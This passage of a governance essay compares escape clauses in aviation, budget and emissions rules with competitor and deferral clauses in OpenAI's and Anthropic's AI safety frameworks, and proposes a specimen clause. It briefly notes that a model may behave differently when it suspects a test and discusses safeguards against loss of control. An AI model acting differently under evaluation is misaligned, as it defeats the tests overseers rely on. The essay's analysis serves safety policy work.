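Equipment lists cover temporary faults. When an aircraft's design does not meet a rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still accept it if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. For example, an extra warning system might make up for a missing physical barrier. The substitute is supposed to leave the amount of protection unchanged.

The FAA's general power to grant exemptions is looser than people often assume. An applicant must explain either how the exemption would provide at least the same level of safety as the rule or why it would not adversely affect safety. The applicant must also explain why the exemption would be in the public interest. The FAA normally publishes a summary of the request and invites comments.

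In late 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for its 737 MAX 7. If pilots left the engine's anti-icing system on for more than about five minutes in dry air, the inlet around the engine could overheat and break apart. Boeing proposed relying on pilots to switch the system off until it had a permanent fix, which it expected by mid-2026. It withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a different MAX model in flight and a senator objected to the exemption.

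Relying on pilots to remember an instruction is a poor substitute for an inlet that cannot overheat, so calling the two equivalent would have been generous. Publication helped because it let opponents object before the FAA decided. But the timing suggests that an unrelated accident also mattered, and other MAX models with the same fault were already flying with the same instruction to pilots.

### Budget rules

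Fiscal rules apply the theory directly, but with less success. The European Union limits each member's budget deficit to 3 per cent of GDP. In 2003 France and Germany both exceeded the limit, and finance ministers put the penalty procedure on hold. This resembles the case in the example where there is no usable clause and a party under pressure breaches the limit anyway, except that France and Germany paid no fine.

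The EU added a general escape clause in 2011 for a severe economic downturn. The Commission and finance ministers activated it in March 2020, when the pandemic clearly met that condition. But the clause had no fixed end date, and governments kept it in force until the end of 2023, by which time the official reasons included the war in Ukraine and energy prices. New rules in 2024 limited each activation to one year, although ministers can renew it.

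Germany's constitution has a stricter clause, which lets parliament exceed the borrowing limit in an emergency beyond the state's control only if it adopts a repayment plan. In 2021 the government moved 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The Constitutional Court cancelled the transfer in November 2023, partly because parliament had not adequately explained the link between the money and the emergency. An independent court thus enforced the emergency condition, though nearly two years late. In 2025 a two-thirds majority amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the limit, a change that no escape clause could have prevented.

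Switzerland's clause lets parliament approve extraordinary spending, but the government must normally make up for it within six years by spending less than the rule otherwise allows. After the pandemic, parliament gave itself until 2035. The longer deadline weakens the requirement, but the debt still has to come out of later budgets.

These governments faced far larger shocks than a broken pump, so repeated extensions may have been good policy. But the extensions show that a trigger or deadline does little to restrain a party that can rewrite the rule.

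### A price at which the cap opens

An emissions trading scheme limits total pollution by issuing a fixed number of permits, which companies can trade. Nobody knows in advance how expensive it will be to stay within that limit, so a price ceiling lets the regulator sell extra permits at a set price. This limits what companies pay per tonne but removes the fixed limit on total emissions.

With a cap of 100 tonnes and a price ceiling of $50 a tonne, companies will make only the cuts that cost less than $50 a tonne. If cutting each of the last five tonnes would cost more, they will buy five extra permits and emit 105 tonnes. The ceiling works like the charge of 8 in the earlier example, and no inspector has to decide whether the companies face an emergency.

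Like averaging over several years, this exchange suits carbon dioxide better than a pollutant that does most of its harm in short peaks.

California's carbon market has had a price ceiling since 2021, starting at $65 a tonne and rising each year by 5 per cent plus inflation. The state must spend the money from any sales at the ceiling on cutting at least as many tonnes elsewhere. In the five-tonne case, the state would have to use the $250 to cut five tonnes elsewhere, which would keep total emissions at 100 if those cuts were real and would not have happened anyway. This requirement was still untested at the end of 2025, because permits sold for far less than the ceiling and no company had needed it.

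The power-station scheme run by north-eastern states has a softer version, a limited reserve of extra permits that go on sale above a trigger price. The trigger was only $4 in 2014 and $6 in 2015, and companies bought the whole reserve in both years. The low price led to frequent use, as Rosendorff and Milner would expect, but the size of the reserve capped how much extra pollution companies could buy.

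Southern California's market for nitrogen oxide permits had no effective price ceiling when an electricity crisis began in 2000. The average permit price rose from about $4,000 a ton to almost $40,000. In 2001 the regulator took the large power producers out of the market and let them pay $15,000 for each ton above their allocation, with the money going to emission cuts elsewhere. The regulator therefore had to design a price ceiling during the crisis.

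### Conditions that recur

Seven conditions recur in these designs, although none of the clauses meets all of them equally well.

| Condition | Nuclear discretion notice | Aircraft equipment list | EU budget clause, 2020–2023 | California's carbon price ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | Failed equipment, expiring clock | Failed item on the list | Severe downturn | Market price |
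| Independent decision | Regulator decides each case | Regulator approves the list in advance | Commission and the governments themselves | None needed |
| Time limit | Rarely over five days | Mostly 3, 10 or 120 days | None fixed | None |
| Substitute protection | Compensatory measures | Flight restrictions and procedures | None | Equal cuts elsewhere |
| Cost to the user | Scrutiny and possible penalties | Restrictions on flights | None | The ceiling price |
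| Publication | Public list of notices | Records for crew and regulator | Public decision | Public prices and sales |
| Automatic return to the limit | Yes | Yes, unless extended once | No | Yes, when the price falls |

Either a serious cost or an independent decision can keep a clause from being used routinely. California's ceiling has no official to judge claims because the price discourages companies that do not need it. An airline pays very little to use an equipment list, but the regulator has already decided which faults it may defer. The clauses that Texan refineries and European carmakers applied to themselves had neither safeguard, so nothing stopped routine use.

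Substitute protection reduces the harm when a party exceeds the limit, whereas the other conditions mainly restrict how often and for how long that happens. Without substitute protection, a clause that is rarely used, brief and expensive to invoke could still leave people unprotected while it applies. That may be tolerable for a limit on budget deficits, but it would be reckless for a reactor safety limit.

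Whether the original limit returns automatically depends on how easily anyone can measure it. A mechanic can see whether a pump works, and a plant manager who wants more time has to persuade someone else before the deadline. The EU's finance ministers had to agree that the emergency was over, although many of their governments benefited from saying it was not.

The evidence for the seven conditions is uneven. The nuclear and aviation clauses operate under regulators that can stop a plant or an aircraft, and that power may explain their record better than their wording does. Both industries also had decades of failure data on which to base their time limits. A regulator that copied the conditions without that power or those data should expect a weaker result.

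## Can an AI safety threshold carry such a clause without being weakened?

OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's Appendix A both fall well short of the seven conditions. The table rates OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which the company is rewriting, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Appendix A lists when Anthropic must delay and leaves the company free in all other circumstances, so its column rates how well the policy limits that freedom.

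| Condition | OpenAI's competitor clause | Anthropic's Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | Partly met. Outsiders can test a competitor's released model, but cannot see all its safeguards | Partly met. The capability test contains numbers, but the scenarios need evidence about competitors that Anthropic expects often to lack |
| Independent decision | Absent. OpenAI's leadership decides, on its own staff's advice | Partly met. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions, and outside reviewers can criticise but not block them |
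| Time limit | Absent | Absent. A report every three to six months revisits the reasoning but ends nothing |
| Substitute protection | Partly met. Safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's, but may fall below OpenAI's own standard | Partly met. Anthropic's own safety plans continue, without proof that they protect as well |
| Cost to the user | Absent. OpenAI saves the cost of the safeguard | Absent. Anthropic can go on building and selling |
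| Publication | Met. OpenAI must announce the change and share supporting information | Partly met. Anthropic publishes its reasoning but may redact it |
| Automatic return to the limit | Absent. OpenAI need not restore the safeguard if the competitor improves | Partly met. A duty to delay begins when a scenario applies, if Anthropic recognises that it does |

OpenAI's clause has the more serious gap. Its use could become routine, because OpenAI faces no real penalty for invoking it and needs no independent approval. The clause passes one test, but only on a generous reading, because OpenAI can weigh competitors' models in its ordinary judgements about safeguards without announcing anything.

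Both companies could add an expiry date immediately. An independent decision is harder because the assessor needs inside access to two rival companies, but such access has become more practical. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with internal resources such as source code, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. METR has also seen confidential evidence at Anthropic. An assessor with access to both companies could compare their safeguards without revealing either one's secrets to the other.

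The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. But the work OpenAI has announced for the assessors is to examine models and safeguards, and it does not include ruling on exceptions.

Anthropic has stricter rules on who may review its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company. However, Anthropic requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come after the decision.

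### Where the comparison breaks down

A carmaker can offset a year of high emissions with a year of low ones, but an AI developer cannot undo the theft of a model by being safer the next year. Averaging can make little difference to the total risk. A developer that runs a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe one year and none the next has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding one, against 98.01 per cent for a developer that runs 1 per cent in both years. But a developer that runs a 6 per cent risk in one year would need five years at zero to bring its average down to 1 per cent. A regulator can tighten a limit on soot after seeing it damage people's lungs, whereas the first clear evidence about a catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself.

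OpenAI built its framework around harms of this type. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework's competitor clause therefore applies to the harms that are hardest to correct later.

Another difference is that nobody measures the total risk from AI, which must not meaningfully increase under OpenAI's condition. California knows how many carbon permits it has issued, so it can tell how many tonnes it has to offset.

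A shared measure of capability would help with part of this problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests basing common thresholds on perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. As a first step, OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time. The proposal follows an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring due before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

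A common measure would make it easier to establish that a competitor's model had crossed a threshold. It would be much less useful for judging harm, which also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. Perplexity, like training compute, may also fail to reflect capability gained from later training and better tools, because these don't necessarily improve a model's prediction of ordinary text.

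AI developers also watch one another, so one company's use of a competitor clause can trigger another's. By contrast, a pump failure at one reactor gives the plant next door no excuse. Suppose five developers each judge the other four once a year, making 20 judgements, and each judgement has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding a competitor's safeguards weaker. The chance of at least one false finding in a year is then 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the mistaken company lowers its own safeguards in response, the other four can truthfully report that a competitor's safeguards are weak. With so few developers, though, a regulator could put an assessor in each one.

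Time limits work less well for AI because models' capabilities can grow quickly during the extra time, whereas a reactor's power does not. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows to about 2.8 times its starting length (2^(6/4)) during a six-month deferral. It would grow only 3 per cent over the five days that a nuclear discretion notice usually allows, but would almost double over the 120 days allowed for the least urgent aircraft repairs.

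A deferral can avoid most of that growth if it covers only one named model and ends when the developer improves that model. Some growth will remain because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same model, which is why OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

Some differences favour AI. Operators of a Westinghouse reactor have up to 37 hours to reach a cold shutdown, whereas a company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, though not copies that people have downloaded. Shutting down a reactor also carries risks, whereas holding back a new AI model mostly costs money, although a delay can deprive defenders of a tool for finding security flaws before attackers do.

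### Tightening, substituting, deferring and waiving

A conditional clause can add a safeguard, replace one with another, postpone one or remove one. Whether people stay protected depends on which of these the clause does and on the kind of harm.

Clauses that tighten a threshold apply extra safeguards while the danger is still uncertain. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's measures included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights.

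Doubt about whether a model is dangerous is a good trigger for tighter controls when the possible harm is large. If extra controls cost one-fiftieth as much as the harm they would prevent from a dangerous model, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 per cent. But a company that must spend money after every worrying result has a reason to test less thoroughly. A fixed testing schedule or an outside tester can reduce that temptation.

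OpenAI tightened its controls sooner than its rules. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected, but did not promise, to update the document before it had any model at the Critical level. In September 2026 it placed Astra at that level while the old text was still in force.

A developer can replace one safeguard with another without weakening protection if it shows that the replacement works as well as the original. OpenAI asks staff in its framework to identify a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a level it should reach, which would give an assessor something to compare. But Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. If a company has not decided how sure it must be that the first safeguard works, it cannot show that the second is equivalent.

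A combination of safeguards is easy to overrate. Suppose a filter that lets through 1 per cent of attacks breaks, and the developer replaces it with two that each let through 10 per cent. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. But if half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, 5 per cent get past both, five times as many as the original filter let through. An assessor therefore has to test the two filters together rather than multiply their separate results.

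Substituting one safeguard for another is well suited to preventing misuse of a model on the developer's own servers, because testers can compare the old and new filters by sending both the same disguised requests. It is less suited to preventing loss of control, since a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. As a model moves from training to release, OpenAI already relies less on sealed-off environments and more on the model's own behaviour. The safety cases it has begun to write are a natural place to argue that one layer of protection can replace another, but someone other than their author has to judge the argument.

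A deferral, which postpones a safeguard for a limited time, can be acceptable for harms that build up slowly or that a company can repair, such as a late report or a fault that sends users wrong bills. It is a poor choice for protecting model weights, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the theft cannot be undone. If a missing safeguard created a 0.1 per cent chance of theft each day, the chance over 30 days would be about 3 per cent. The nuclear discretion notice is safer than a plain deferral because the plant must also take compensatory measures.

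A competitor clause is a waiver because it removes a safeguard without requiring an equivalent. This leaves protection intact only if the safeguard was achieving nothing, for example because a thief could download an equally capable model instead. Williams and colleagues note that people occasionally use similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that others already hold may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, whereas AI companies grant the waivers to themselves. Accidents increase with the number of users, so a waiver almost necessarily adds harm from accidents.

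### A limit that nobody keeps

The best argument for unconditional limits is that a single mistaken exception can cost more than all the justified ones save. Suppose each justified use of a clause saves a company $100 million, and each mistaken use leads to $100 billion of damage. The clause then saves more than it costs only if fewer than about one use in 1,000 is mistaken. Companies know too little about one another's models and safeguards to credibly claim that level of reliability. An unconditional limit also gives a developer more reason to prepare, because it knows it won't be granted an exception.

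One argument for such a clause is that a limit protects no one if the company abandons it as soon as compliance becomes expensive. Anthropic abandoned its strict rule on adequate safeguards in this way in February 2026. A narrow clause might have kept most of the rule in force and shown the public exactly what Anthropic was giving up.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely the company is to keep the strict limit. Suppose the strict limit cuts a risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent if the company keeps it, but leaves the risk at 1 per cent if the company abandons it. Suppose also that a limit with a clause reliably cuts the risk to 0.3 per cent. The strict limit is then better only if the chance that the company keeps it is above about 78 per cent, since 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 1 is about 0.3.

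Companies may also overestimate the cost of keeping a strict limit. Williams and colleagues point out that high standards can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for later regulation and protect its reputation after an incident. These benefits would not offset the cost of a year-long pause but may offset that of many smaller safeguards.

The reply supports a limit that companies can comply with, but that limit need not include a waiver. A substitute safeguard or a short deferral could relieve the same pressure with less risk.

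A limit in a self-written policy is also always partly conditional, because the company can amend the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so a weaker limit can apply on the day the public learns of it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change but doesn't require a waiting period before the change takes effect. The power to amend therefore works as an escape clause that needs no triggering event or outside approval and never expires. A waiting period of two months would at least give staff, customers and regulators time to object.

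Rules that bind every developer would deal with the competitive pressure directly. OpenAI's November proposal would require any developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It has no competitor clause. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company also wants international standards that define good evidence and set a minimum rigour for safeguards. Anthropic's policy says that third parties governing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry. Both companies have an interest in rules that constrain their rivals, but the argument is sound, because a competitor clause would have no purpose if every developer had to meet the same standard and somebody enforced it.

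An international agreement could still need exemptions, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how they can shrink. Rich countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, by 2005, but could apply for "critical use" exemptions where no feasible alternative existed. A technical committee reviewed the applications, and the member countries decided how much to allow. The United States received an exemption for about 9,500 tonnes in 2005, more than a third of its 1991 baseline, and had none by 2017. Gradually shrinking exemptions suited ozone damage, which builds up gradually and reverses slowly, so they are a better model for AI harms that accumulate than for a single catastrophic failure.

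Reactor licences have a few safety limits that no discretion notice can relax, and many lower-level conditions that are more flexible. AI rules could do the same. The unconditional limits might include a ban on publishing the weights of a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI's recent practice of training frontier models with no live internet access. A developer can always obey the ban on publishing weights by doing nothing, so it is hard to argue that compliance is impossible.

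### A specimen clause

The example clause below is for a law or licence. It combines substitution with a short deferral and covers only safeguards against misuse.

1. A developer may apply when a required safeguard on a model that it runs on its own servers fails for a reason it could not reasonably have prevented. A competitor's conduct is never a ground.
2. The developer must switch off the functions that the safeguard protects as soon as it discovers the failure. They stay off until an outside assessor, whom the regulator appoints, approves a substitute. No answer counts as a refusal.
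3. The assessor may approve a substitute only after tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets the level set for the original safeguard.
4. Approval covers one named model and lasts 14 days, without renewal. It ends earlier if the developer makes the model more capable.
5. The developer gives up its profit from the affected functions during that time and publishes a notice within two days of approval.
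6. When approval ends, the functions switch off unless the assessor has confirmed that the original safeguard works again.
7. The clause never applies to the theft or publication of weights, or to safeguards against loss of control.

Suppose a company runs a model that helps with biological research. Its licence requires a filter that lets through less than 1 per cent of disguised requests for help with weapons. On day 0 a researcher finds a new disguise that gets past the filter 30 per cent of the time. The company stops the model from answering any user's biology questions.

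On day 1 the company applies to restore them for 2,000 laboratory scientists whose identities it has checked. As a substitute, it proposes a second filter and has a staff member read each flagged request before the model answers. The assessor tests the substitute with 299 requests, the minimum for a 1 per cent limit, drawn at random from a large test set that includes the new disguise, and none gets through. The assessor approves the substitute on day 3, which makes day 17 the last possible day. By day 5 the company has published its notice.

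On day 9 the company wants to give the scientists a stronger version of the model, but it waits because doing so would end the approval. It retrains the original filter, which passes the full test on day 15, and the assessor confirms the result on day 16. Ordinary users can get biology answers again, and the company hands over 13 days of profit at $40,000 a day, or $520,000. If the filter had failed the test, the functions would have been switched off again on day 17, even for scientists working on vaccines.

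That last result is harsh, but granting an extension would make another more likely. The 14-day limit also suits the pace of the field. If the length of task that models across the industry can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8 per cent in 14 days.

The test is the weakest part of the design because 299 clean results cover only the requests in the test set, and a real attacker will invent new ones. An assessor could also give skilled testers a fixed number of hours to try anything they like, but a pass would then be harder to express as a percentage.

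The clause also does not help a developer that fears a competitor will overtake it, which is the concern behind Anthropic's policy. Only common standards could relieve that pressure.

The charge could also encourage companies to hide faults. If the penalty for hiding one were $1 million, the maximum in SB 53, a company facing the $520,000 charge would expect to save money by hiding the broken filter whenever it thought the chance of being caught was below 52 per cent. The regulator would need a larger fine, or an assessor who could read the filter's logs without waiting for the company to report a fault.
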